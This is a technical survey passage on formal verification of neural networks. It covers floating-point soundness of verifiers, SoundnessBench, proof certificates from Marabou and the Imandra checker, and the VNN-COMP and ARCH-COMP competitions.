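Their main example is a car that has to stay on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the wind can change by at most 1, and the position sensor can be wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the latest sensor reading s and the previous one r, and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The specification says that if both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, then

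|c + 2s − r| < 1.25.

This inequality is enough to keep the car on the road. If c were exactly r − 2s and the sensor were perfect, the new velocity would cancel the car's current position and the current wind. The next position would equal the change in the wind, which is at most 1. Sensor errors add at most 0.75, because the latest reading counts twice. The network's deviation from r − 2s adds less than 1.25. The car therefore stays within 3 units of the centre, the next reading stays within 3.25, and the argument applies again at the following step.

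Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof in all four provers. The car in that proof moves in discrete steps, but they also used Rocq to prove that a medical device that follows differential equations stays safe for unlimited time. They believe this is the first result of its kind in a general-purpose theorem prover.

A user of Vehicle still has to trust its translations and Marabou's answer, which the theorem prover accepts as an assumption without repeating the search. If Marabou is wrong about a network, the car may leave the road, although the theorem still holds for every network that satisfies the inequality.

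## Rounding errors and the soundness of neural network verifiers

A neural network verifier's verdict of "safe" may apply to the network as a mathematical function or to the program that will run on a particular machine. Most verifiers check only the mathematical function, and many use ordinary floating-point arithmetic without bounding their own rounding errors. Since 2020, researchers have shown that this can produce wrong verdicts, and a few have built verifiers that cover the program as it runs, rounding included.

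### Three meanings of "safe"

Rounding occurs both in the verifier's calculations and in the network's. A verifier can ignore both, control only its own, or account for both.

| What "safe" means | Verifier's rounding | Network's rounding | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mathematical network is safe, unless rounding misled the verifier | ignored | ignored | α,β-CROWN, Marabou, CORA |
| The mathematical network is safe | controlled | ignored | PyRAT on a CPU |
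| The program that runs is safe | controlled | covered | ERAN |

Suppose a neuron adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, and its output must be at least 0.5. Interval arithmetic that subtracts first proves that the mathematical network meets this requirement. But a deployed single-precision program that adds from left to right outputs 0, so it violates the requirement even though the proof is correct.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, CORA, NeuralSAT, nnenum and NNV among the verifiers that assume both the network and the verifier itself compute in real arithmetic. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot) also describes a significant gap between the theory behind most leading verifiers and their floating-point implementations.

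PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, propagates zonotopes through the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reprints a description in which PyRAT's developers claim "floating-point soundness on CPU". Murray cites PyRAT's outward rounding as a way to control errors in the verifier's own computation, which is a weaker guarantee than covering the deployed program. The developers' claim also doesn't extend to answers computed on a GPU, which PyRAT uses for larger networks. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in the 2025 competition but on one with a GPU in 2026.

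### Verified networks that behave differently

Complete verifiers are supposed to give exact answers, but Zombori, Banhelyi and colleagues point out in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that this holds only if the network uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic and the verifier is reliable. They showed that rounding errors can make such a verifier accept a network that isn't robust when it runs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) found inputs that contradicted the answers of two verifiers. Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 that the order of additions or the precision of the deployed program can also determine whether a verified network behaves as verified.

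These failures happen only when the property holds with almost no margin, or when someone has chosen the weights so that rounding has an unusually large effect. Murray's experiments show how different the two situations are. They use a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that works in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so rounding in the certifier can't cause any error.

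The certifier checks whether an image classifier gives the same answer when the image changes by at most a distance ε. Murray tested it on three ordinary networks and found 30 false certificates for each, but only for values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Users would normally choose ε between 0.14 and 0.3, where a search from the certified test images found no counterexample.

Murray then altered the weights of one network to amplify its rounding errors. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within that distance that the network classified differently when run. A similarly altered network for colour photographs had 370 false certificates, about 8 percent of its total. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true counts may be higher.

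Someone who trained a network themselves therefore has less reason to worry about rounding than someone who downloaded one from an untrusted source. But a verifier that assumes real arithmetic can't distinguish between these cases.

### Bounds that follow the deployed program

Szász and colleagues also show that plain interval bounds cover the deployed program if they follow its precision and exact order of operations.

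The reason is that rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if a is at most b, then a rounded is at most b rounded. Suppose the verifier's intervals contain the program's values before an addition. The verifier performs the same addition on the bounds and rounds them outward, so the new interval contains the program's rounded result. The same argument applies to every operation from the input to the output. For the neuron above, working from left to right gives the interval from 0 to 2, which contains the program's output of 0, so the verifier correctly fails to prove that the output is at least 0.5.

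A verifier can also be unsound if it uses a different precision from the program it checks. Half precision keeps 11 significant binary digits, so a half-precision program computes 2,048 + 1 as 2,048. A verifier that uses single precision gets exactly 2,049, so its interval doesn't contain the program's result.

Following the exact order of additions is difficult in practice. There are three ways to add three numbers in pairs, and more than 34 million ways to add ten. The order can change with the processor or the software library, and users often don't know which one they will get. Jia and Rinard conclude that users who want sound results have few choices, especially if they deploy accelerated implementations.

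The result also doesn't carry over directly to tighter methods such as CROWN and zonotopes. These combine the weights of several layers before computing a final bound, rather than repeating the program's operations one by one, so they need a separate allowance for the network's rounding. Plain intervals don't need this allowance but can be far too wide, as in the example where two layers of 100 neurons widened them a hundredfold.

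### An allowance for rounding

Murray's own method adds such an allowance to a Lipschitz check. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. Suppose a network scores the correct class 0.9 above another class, and this lead can change by at most 2 per unit of distance between inputs. If ε is 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 0.6 within that distance, so the correct class still scores higher.

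A rounded program has no useful constant of this kind. Suppose a neuron computes 2²⁴ + x − 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision. Increasing x from 1 to the next larger single-precision number, about 1.00000012, changes the output from 0 to 2.

Murray therefore keeps the constant for the mathematical network and separately bounds how far the program's output can differ from that network's. The check subtracts one bound for the rounding error at the original input and another for the rounding error at any input within ε of it. If these bounds are 0.05 and 0.06, a lead of 0.9 leaves 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.11 = 0.19, and the certificate is valid. A lead of 0.7 would pass a check that assumes real arithmetic, but it fails this one because 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.11 = −0.01.

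The method computes the allowances layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. The layer also adds new rounding errors. In single precision, a sum of 3,072 products can be wrong by up to about 0.018 percent of the total size of those products. This limit holds for every order of addition, so the verifier doesn't need to know which order the program uses. In half precision, the same formula gives a limit larger than that total, and the method certified nothing.

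The table shows the percentage of test inputs that Murray's program certified. Five networks recognise images, and HIGGS classifies particle-physics data. The last column is the time per input for the standard floating-point check on a laptop.

| Network | Real arithmetic | Floating point | Floating point, with measurements | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 2.0 |
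| Fashion MNIST | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 | 5.7 |
| HIGGS | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 | 4.1 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 3.5 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 7.7 |

The measurements come from running the network a second time in double precision. At the original input, the difference between the two runs, plus a small bound on the second run's error, replaces a worst-case estimate. The sizes of the intermediate values also help tighten the estimate for nearby inputs. This takes more time, up to 16 milliseconds per input.

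CIFAR-10 lost far more certificates than the others. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and a typical CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as large as ε, compared with 35 times for the EMNIST network with 62 classes. That EMNIST network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but lost only about one percentage point, so network size doesn't explain the difference.

Murray compared these results with ERAN, which adds an allowance for rounding error to each product in its analysis. On CIFAR-10, accounting for rounding reduced the share of images that were both certified and correctly classified from 41.3 percent in real arithmetic to 3.0 percent for ERAN, and from 36.0 to 27.5 percent for Murray's program. On MNIST, ERAN's share fell only from 97.1 to 96.7 percent. These figures favour ERAN, because Murray had adjusted it to undercount single-precision errors and because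 it certified a smaller region around each image. ERAN's single-precision version as released certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks. In double precision, neither program lost any certificates when it accounted for rounding.

Tracking the certifier's own rounding errors was also much faster than avoiding them. Computing the spectral norms for CIFAR-10 with exact fractions takes tens of hours. Murray used double precision and tracked the rounding error, which took 19.5 seconds and gave upper bounds that agreed with the exact method's to about ten digits.

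Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that has no machine-checked proof. Murray developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, then reviewed the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements. As with GPT-5's proofs in KeYmaera X, the prover checks every step but not whether the definitions are the right ones.

The guarantee assumes standard rounding to the nearest number and activations that introduce no rounding of their own, which includes ReLU but excludes sigmoid and tanh. It doesn't cover hardware operations that depart from the standard, so it applies to a well-defined program rather than to every device that might run the network.

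### Mixed-integer programs and C code

FMIPVerify uses mixed-integer linear programming to account for floating-point execution. It represents rounded values by intervals of real numbers and includes these in the optimisation problem. According to Murray, its developers tested it on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, which gives 49 inputs instead of the usual 784. The networks were about a tenth the size of Murray's. Unlike a method that relies on a single Lipschitz constant, a mixed-integer method can search through combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, but the number of combinations can double with each additional neuron.

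Another approach is to verify the network's source code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) translates networks into C and gives them to general program verifiers. The code specifies the operations explicitly, so this approach can model the deployed program more closely than methods that start from the mathematical network. But the largest network in the paper's benchmark has about 170,000 parameters, fewer than Murray's smallest network, and most runs ended in a timeout, an error or the answer "unknown". Neither approach yet handles the networks with millions of parameters for which bound propagation is useful.

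### Counterexamples in the competition

Rounding also makes it harder to judge an "unsafe" answer. In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, a tool that answers "unsafe" must submit an input that violates the property. The organisers run the network on this input and check the output. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

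They therefore evaluated the results twice, with no tolerance and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table shows the number of incorrect results in the main part of the competition. The organisers' count also includes reported violations without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
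| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

For every tool, the rise exactly equals the fall in the number of "safe" answers that the organisers counted as correct. With the tolerance, the organisers accepted more counterexamples as valid, so they rejected the "safe" answers other tools had given for the same problems.

SobolBox accounts for 382 of the 433 additional errors. It estimates a network's range of outputs from samples, and its developer acknowledges that its "safe" answers are unsound. The other 51 errors aren't necessarily mistakes, because the tolerance of 10⁻⁶ can make a correct answer count as an error. For example, if an output must stay below 1.5 and its true maximum is 1.4999995, "safe" is correct, but an input that reaches this maximum counts as a violation within the tolerance.

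Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for 2026 to address this problem. They now check the submitted input against the original limits with no tolerance, then run the network on a CPU with a fixed software version. If the output violates the property with no tolerance, the counterexample is valid and can overrule another tool's "safe" answer. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full credit, but the organisers don't count other tools' "safe" answers as wrong.

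With the limit of 1.5, an input that produces 1.49995 would fall into this separate class, while one that produces 1.499 would be incorrect. If the largest permitted input is 1, an input of 1.0000001 is invalid whatever the output.

The 2026 rules resemble dReal's δ-weakening, in which "unsatisfiable" and "δ-satisfiable" can both be acceptable answers near the boundary. In both cases, a near-violation doesn't disprove a claim that the original property holds. The 2025 evaluation with tolerance didn't make this distinction. However, dReal loosens every constraint, including the limits on the inputs, whereas the 2026 rules loosen only the conditions on the output. dReal also bounds its own errors before it answers "unsatisfiable", while the competition accepts a "safe" answer from any tool unless there is evidence against it.

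A fixed reference run makes the judgement repeatable but doesn't establish what the network computes in exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary may change class when the numerical details change. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ can't cover every rounding error either, because the neuron that adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ can be off by 1.

The organisers recorded 1,135 incorrect results in 2026. Agate, an early version of a new tool, accounts for 955 of them, and its developer reported a bug that produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, α,β-CROWN one and PyRAT none. The tools, benchmarks and rules all differed from 2025, so comparing the two years' totals doesn't show whether verifiers became less reliable.

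### SoundnessBench

If no tool finds a counterexample, the competition's organisers have little basis for rejecting a "safe" answer. In 2023, Marabou reported verifying every instance of a benchmark with vision transformers, a type of image network. The organisers later found that these results were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for such errors. They trained small networks to give wrong answers at ten secret inputs each and right answers at inputs that an automated search was likely to try. They then ran stronger searches and kept only the wrong answers that these also missed, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. A verifier that answers "safe" for any of these cases must be wrong. The benchmark also contains cases without a planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every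 property is false.

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per case. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave ten false "safe" answers when they split the problem by neuron states, all on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small windows of an image with their averages. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29, on networks with tanh activations or transformers. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, though neither could run the transformers.

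Rounding didn't cause the errors with average pooling. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use a library called auto_LiRPA, which treated neighbouring windows as if they never overlapped. On a row of six pixels, windows three pixels wide produce two averages if they sit side by side, but four if each starts one pixel after the start of the previous one. In the second case, the library computed bounds for the first without giving a warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected that its errors came from its connection to the commercial solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

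The pooling error occurred because the library was analysing a different function, so neither outward rounding nor exact arithmetic would have prevented it. Two tools that share a library can also make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

A good result on SoundnessBench also has limits. Most of the planted counterexamples were not found by any tool, and a verifier that always times out never gives a false "safe" answer. On one group of image networks, PyRAT verified only 12.5 percent of the cases without planted counterexamples, compared with 32.5 percent for α,β-CROWN.

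VNN-COMP has since adopted a version of SoundnessBench. It also includes SAT ReLU, a set of 100 networks that encode logical formulas, half of them satisfiable. The organisers know the right answer for each network, so they can detect both false "safe" and false "unsafe" answers. These tests can reveal a faulty verifier but can't confirm a "safe" answer on another network. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require a proof with each "safe" answer.

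## Proof certificates for neural network verifiers

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a "safe" answer is harder to check because it covers every input in the box. A failed search for a counterexample proves little, as SoundnessBench showed.

A proof certificate is data that a verifier outputs with the answer "safe" so that a separate, much simpler program can check that answer. If the check succeeds, bugs and rounding errors in the verifier don't matter. KeYmaera X's kernel checks invariants from untrusted solvers in the same way. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) knew of no network verifier that could produce such certificates, and they added this ability to Marabou.

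### The Farkas lemma and a proof tree

Marabou's certificates rely on the Farkas lemma: if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, we can always multiply each one by a non-negative number and add the results to get a contradiction. For instance, x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 add up to 0 ≤ −1. The multipliers, here 1, 1 and 1, are the certificate.

Isac and colleagues use a version of Farkas' lemma for equations whose variables each have a lower and an upper limit. Every equation has zero on one side, so if you multiply the other sides by constants and add them, the sum must also equal zero. If the sum's largest possible value within the limits is negative, the equations have no solution within those limits. A linear programming solver produces suitable multipliers as a by-product of its search.

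The lemma doesn't apply directly to a ReLU, because a ReLU isn't linear. It becomes linear once we know whether it is active, so the verifier splits on ReLUs into active and inactive cases. The certificate is therefore a tree with one set of multipliers at each leaf.

Take the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. It computes |x|, so y can't reach 1.5. To prove this, write p and q for the two ReLU outputs, and a = p − x and b = q + x for the amounts by which they exceed their inputs. All four lie between 0 and 1. A counterexample would have y ≥ 1.5 and satisfy three equations:

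1. p + q − y = 0
2. x + a − p = 0
3. b − x − q = 0

Without a split there is no contradiction, since the assignment x = 0, p = q = a = b = 0.75, y = 1.5 satisfies every constraint except the ReLUs. So we split on the first ReLU.

| Leaf | New fact | Multipliers | Combined equation | Largest possible left-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | p = 0 | 1, 0, 0 | p + q − y = 0 | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
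| x ≥ 0 | a = 0 | 1, 1, 1 | a + b − y = 0 | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

In both leaves, a quantity that must be zero is at most −0.5. Every x belongs to at least one leaf, so no counterexample exists. The checker only has to confirm that the split covers all cases, then multiply and add.

The multipliers don't have to be exact. If a floating-point solver returned 1, 0.999 and 1.001 for the second leaf, x, p and q would no longer cancel completely, but the combination would still be at most −0.498. Because the variables are bounded, the error from the leftover terms is bounded too, and the proof holds as long as the margin is larger than that error. Repairing sum-of-squares proofs is harder because a rounded matrix has to satisfy its equations exactly.

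The tree can grow too large. Each further split can double the number of leaves, and complexity theory gives no reason to expect short proofs of safety in general.

### Marabou's proofs and the Imandra checker

Marabou avoids many splits by tightening the bounds on variables, sometimes using the ReLUs as well as the equations. Suppose a neuron's input is at most 7 and its output is at most 5. An active ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so the input can't exceed 5. The Farkas lemma doesn't cover this step, so Marabou records it as a separate lemma, with multipliers that prove the output's bound and a rule that derives the input's new bound from it.

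Isac and colleagues tested proof production on the ACAS Xu networks. It added 5.7 percent to the running time on average and succeeded in almost all cases. Checking a proof was usually considerably faster than solving the original problem. The full slowdown can be larger, because Marabou has to switch off some of its optimisations when it produces proofs.

Their checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so it could contain bugs or make rounding errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, rebuilt it in Imandra, a theorem prover whose language is also a programming language. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and Imandra has verified a proof that whenever the checker accepts a tree, the problem at the root has no solution. The main parts of this proof are the Farkas lemma for the leaves, which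 took nearly 200 lines, and a proof that every solution of a problem remains a solution in at least one branch of each split. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, calls this the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

Desmartin and colleagues ran it on two sets of problems, and it accepted every proof.

| Problems | ReLUs | Proofs checked | Solving (s) | C++ checker (s) | Imandra checker (s) |
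|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision prediction | 137 | 276 | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

By average time, checking in Imandra took almost five times as long as finding the proof, and roughly 900 to 8,000 times as long as checking in C++. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that the slowness comes from exact arithmetic and from storing vectors as plain lists in which most entries are zero. Better data structures might therefore save much of that time.

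The test also included only proofs smaller than 5 megabytes, and the team turned off the ReLU-based lemmas, which Marabou needs for larger networks. The Imandra checker can process such lemmas, but nobody had yet proved that it does so correctly.

### Smaller proofs

Marabou's proofs can exhaust a computer's memory. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues found that an average ACAS Xu proof contained 302,021 sets of multipliers, counting both leaves and lemmas. Each set can have an entry for each of the network's roughly 600 equations. Storing every entry in double precision would take about 1.5 gigabytes per proof. With a 16-gigabyte limit, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 problems.

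Most of the lemmas are unnecessary, because Marabou records each one when it derives it, before it is clear whether the final proof will need it. The minimisation works backwards from each leaf and keeps only the lemmas used to derive the contradiction. It then removes more lemmas as long as the contradiction still holds. For example, if the combined equation at a leaf is at most −2, and one lemma accounts for −1 of that, the contradiction holds without the lemma.

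The table shows averages for one version of the algorithm.

| Benchmark | Neurons with activations | Proof size before | Proof size after | Solving before (s) | Solving after (s) | Checking before (s) | Checking after (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 266 | 295 | 66 | 7.8 |
| Cersyve (control certificates) | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 87 | 93 | 14 | 2.6 |
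| CORA (handwritten digits) | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,278 | 1,583 | 1,633 | 266 |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 112 | 55,343 | 34,853 | 61 | 60 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 14.7 | 14.9 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

On the CORA networks, the largest in the test, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them. With unneeded lemmas removed, checking took less time than finding the proofs, although this version slowed solving by 24 percent. On ACAS Xu, the simplest version eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of properties proved from 82 to 107, though 29 problems then ran out of time at the five-hour limit.

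These times are for the C++ checker. If the Imandra checker were slower by the same factors as before, it would need about 2 to 18 hours for an average minimised ACAS Xu proof. This is a crude extrapolation from much smaller proofs, but it suggests the certified checker isn't yet practical on the field's oldest benchmark.

The C++ checker also rejected a proof on one ACAS Xu problem, in at least some runs. Isac and colleagues suspect that Marabou is numerically unstable on that problem. The property may still hold, but Marabou's "safe" result for it is unreliable.

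Proofs can also speed up the search that produces them. *PICID* (2025) uses proofs for clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers in which the program records why one part of a search failed so it can skip other parts that would fail for the same reason. In the example above, the proof for x ≤ 0 uses only p = 0, the upper limit on q and the assumption y ≥ 1.5. If the verifier had first split on ten other neurons, the same multipliers would still rule out every subproblem in which the first ReLU is inactive.

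### Proofs about a simplified network

A smaller network should also have a smaller proof. CORA can simplify a network by removing neurons with similar ranges and replacing their effect on the next layer with an interval. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part certificate for this approach. Marabou proves that the simplified network is safe, and a second proof shows that the simplified network's range of outputs always includes the original network's output.

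In their example, three hidden neurons have the ranges 0 to 0, 0 to 0, and 0.09 to 0.11, and feed the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, so the simplified network drops them and adds that interval to the output. A program can check this step just by repeating the multiplication.

The paper contains an error that such a program would catch. When it translates the simplified network for Marabou, it mistakenly adds the interval from −0.05 to 0.45, which is the range it gives for the final output. When all four inputs are 1, the original network outputs 0.2, but the two remaining neurons contribute 0.7, so the simplified network could output only values between 0.65 and 1.15. Marabou could then produce a valid proof about a network that doesn't cover the original one. The paper's formal proof of the simplification uses the correct interval.

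Elboher and colleagues present this as work in progress, without an implementation, so there are no proof sizes or running times to compare with Marabou's.

### Exporting the bounds of a GPU verifier

The fastest verifiers don't solve a linear program at each leaf. α,β-CROWN bounds each ReLU above and below by straight lines and combines these bounds backwards through the network, for many subproblems at once. If a ReLU's input s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is at most u(s − l)/(u − l) and at least αs, for any α between 0 and 1. The tool adjusts α to get the tightest result. It also gives each split a multiplier β, which can be any non-negative number.

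In the example with two ReLUs, these lines give p ≤ (1 + x)/2 and q ≤ (1 − x)/2, which add up to p + q ≤ 1, so the split is unnecessary. Marabou's certificates don't cover such lines. Isac and colleagues leave them for future work because a proof would have to justify every line as well as the final sum.

In principle, α,β-CROWN already computes everything that a certificate needs. Every floating-point number is an exact fraction, and any permitted α and β give a valid bound, so rounding them can loosen the bound but can't make it false. Rounding the slope of the upper line, however, can make the bound false. With l = −1 and u = 2, the slope is ⅔, and a program that rounds it to 0.666 gets an upper limit of 1.998 at s = 2, where the true output is 2. A checker should therefore compute this line itself from l and u.

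The bounds l and u also need proofs, because they come from the same calculation on earlier layers. A network with 1,000 ReLUs has 2,000 such bounds. The verifier could prove them once for the whole input box and reuse them in every subproblem, but they would be looser than bounds computed for each subproblem, so it might need more splits.

The number of subproblems is probably the main obstacle. If a verifier splits on 20 neurons along every path, it produces about a million subproblems. For a network with a million weights, one backward pass per subproblem takes about 10¹² multiplications in total. A program that performs ten million exact multiplications per second would need 28 hours. Exact fractions also get longer with every layer, and the product of ten single-precision weights can have 240 binary digits. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding would avoid this growth and could be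 a hundred times faster, but it would add floating-point hardware to the trusted base.

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) develops a format for such certificates. Each step of a verifier, such as tightening a bound or discarding a subproblem, comes with a list of fractions. A checker multiplies known inequalities by these fractions and adds the results. In one example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ are at most 1, and the outputs are z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − ¾) and z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − ¾). The linear upper bounds on the outputs are z₁ ≤ x₁/4 and z₂ ≤ x₂/4. Multiplying the two input limits by ¼ and the two output bounds by 1, then adding all four, proves that z₁ + z₂ is at most ½.

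The next certificate in the paper is wrong. It is meant to rule out z₁ + z₂ ≥ 7/12, but it multiplies the input limits by 0, so x₁ and x₂ don't cancel. Gokavarapu writes that the checker accepts it, but the checker as defined would reject it. If those two multipliers are ¼ instead, the sum is the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/12 and the proof is valid. The claim is therefore true, but the error shows that even a five-number certificate can easily be wrong when nobody runs the check.

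Gokavarapu also proves that a contradiction among inequalities in d variables never needs more than d + 1 of them. This limits the size of each leaf but not the number of leaves. In a network, d can include every neuron's input and output, so a leaf for an ACAS Xu network might still need about 600 fractions. The worked examples have only one or two ReLUs, so they don't show how the method performs on networks of realistic size.

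In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, who develop NeuralSAT, propose a format that leaves out the multipliers and records only the tree of active and inactive neurons. For the example with two ReLUs, the whole proof would be "split on the first ReLU". Any tool that splits on ReLUs can write such a proof, including one that computes its bounds on a GPU. But the checker has to solve an optimisation problem at each leaf to show that the leaf has no solution, so users have to trust a solver again, though a different one from the verifier's.

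### Verifiers with correctness proofs of their own

Another option is to prove the verifier correct, so that its answers need no certificates. Desmartin and colleagues consider this close to infeasible for a mature tool like Marabou, which is a complex library that runs on several platforms. It is feasible for simpler methods. Tobler and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to write the exact certifier that Murray tested. Its correctness proof covers every answer it gives about the mathematical network. However, the certifier relies on a single Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes and doesn't split the problem into cases, so it can fail on many true properties that branch and bound would prove.

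Avaljot Singh and colleagues instead verify the design of bound-propagation tools. They created a language for writing the rules a tool uses to enclose each kind of neuron, and an SMT solver searches for a case where a rule gives a wrong enclosure. For a ReLU, it would search for numbers l, s and u for which the upper line lies below the true output. If there are none, the rule is sound for every network. Elboher and colleagues suggest expressing their simplification step in this language. A proof that a rule is sound doesn't rule out rounding errors or bugs in a separate GPU program that applies it.

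A certificate checker could also be built in other provers. Desmartin and colleagues name Isabelle/HOL, Lean and Rocq as candidates, but they chose Imandra mainly because it automates more of the proof and runs the checker efficiently.

### What the certificate is about

A Marabou certificate starts from a list of equations that some program has to derive from the network's file. Most verifiers read the ONNX format, which has no formal definition. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, its documentation for convolution, a basic operation in image networks, explains only that the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Two programs can therefore interpret the same file differently.

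If the library that mishandled overlapping pooling windows had written the equations for a certificate, the checker would have confirmed a valid proof about the wrong network. To catch the error, the checker would have needed its own translation of the file. Desmartin and colleagues plan to address part of this problem by connecting their checker to the specification language Vehicle through a translation that is proved correct.

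Even a perfect translation describes the network in real arithmetic, so the certificate does not cover rounding errors in the deployed program. Isac and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which applies to all the certificates described here. Exact arithmetic in the checker removes rounding errors only from the proof. A certificate for the deployed program would need an inequality bounding the rounding error of each operation, or an allowance like Murray's.

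### Proofs as a competition requirement

The organisers of VNN-COMP listed mandatory proofs for "safe" answers as a longer-term goal in both 2025 and 2026. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 rules, under which a "safe" answer earns ten points, or loses 150 points if another tool submits a valid counterexample. A tool therefore still gains points on average if fewer than one in 16 of its "safe" answers are wrong, even if other tools submit counterexamples to all the wrong ones.

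Requiring proof certificates would exclude most current results. Isac and colleagues tested the proof-producing version of Marabou on every competition benchmark it could reasonably handle, but there were only four, one of them in reduced form. The largest network they tested had 1,750 ReLUs, while the competition includes vision transformers and VGG-16, an image network with more than 100 million weights. Marabou didn't enter the 2026 competition, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a kind of bound that Marabou's proof format doesn't yet support.

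## The two verification competitions and the tools that remain

Developers have entered hybrid-system tools in the yearly ARCH-COMP competition since 2017 and neural network verifiers in VNN-COMP since 2020. ARCH-COMP publishes results without ranking the tools, while VNN-COMP scores and ranks them. The entry lists show which tools people still maintain, and the results show which methods work best.

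### Votes and points

ARCH-COMP's participants choose the benchmark problems together and tune their tools for each one. At the closing workshop, the audience votes for a winning tool in each category and for the most impressive result overall. Abate and colleagues, who organise the competition, care less about speed and memory use than about whether a tool can solve interesting problems at all.

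VNN-COMP's organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, however many problems the benchmark contains.

This makes the penalty much heavier on small benchmarks. In 2026, one benchmark had 12 problems and another had 1,080. A tool with 11 right answers and one wrong one would score −40 points on the small benchmark. On the large one, the 150-point penalty is about 1.4 percent of the points available.

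This system would be hard to copy in ARCH-COMP. VNN-COMP's organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a hybrid-system run that violates the specification usually involves exponentials or similar functions, whose values are almost always irrational. Abate and colleagues explain that a referee can therefore refute a claimed run but can rarely confirm one. Network verifiers also share standard file formats, whereas most hybrid-system tools have their own, and a 2005 survey found five fundamentally different definitions of how a hybrid automaton behaves.

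### Rounding and certificates in ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP's published format has no rule about rounding, so CORA competes in the same category as tools with rigorous error bounds, such as Ariadne.

As of the 2023 edition, the organisers had not used certificates either. Abate and colleagues argue that even checking an invariant within a single mode is undecidable in general, so checking a certificate can be as hard as solving the original problem. Polynomial systems with polynomial invariants are an exception, so ARCH-COMP could ask for certificates on some of its benchmarks. Tools in the theorem-proving category already produce proofs.

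The competition relies mainly on scrutiny from participants, who can inspect each other's submissions. Unexpectedly good results attract attention. Abate and colleagues report no cheating, but several lucky results that came from mistakes in a model or a specification.

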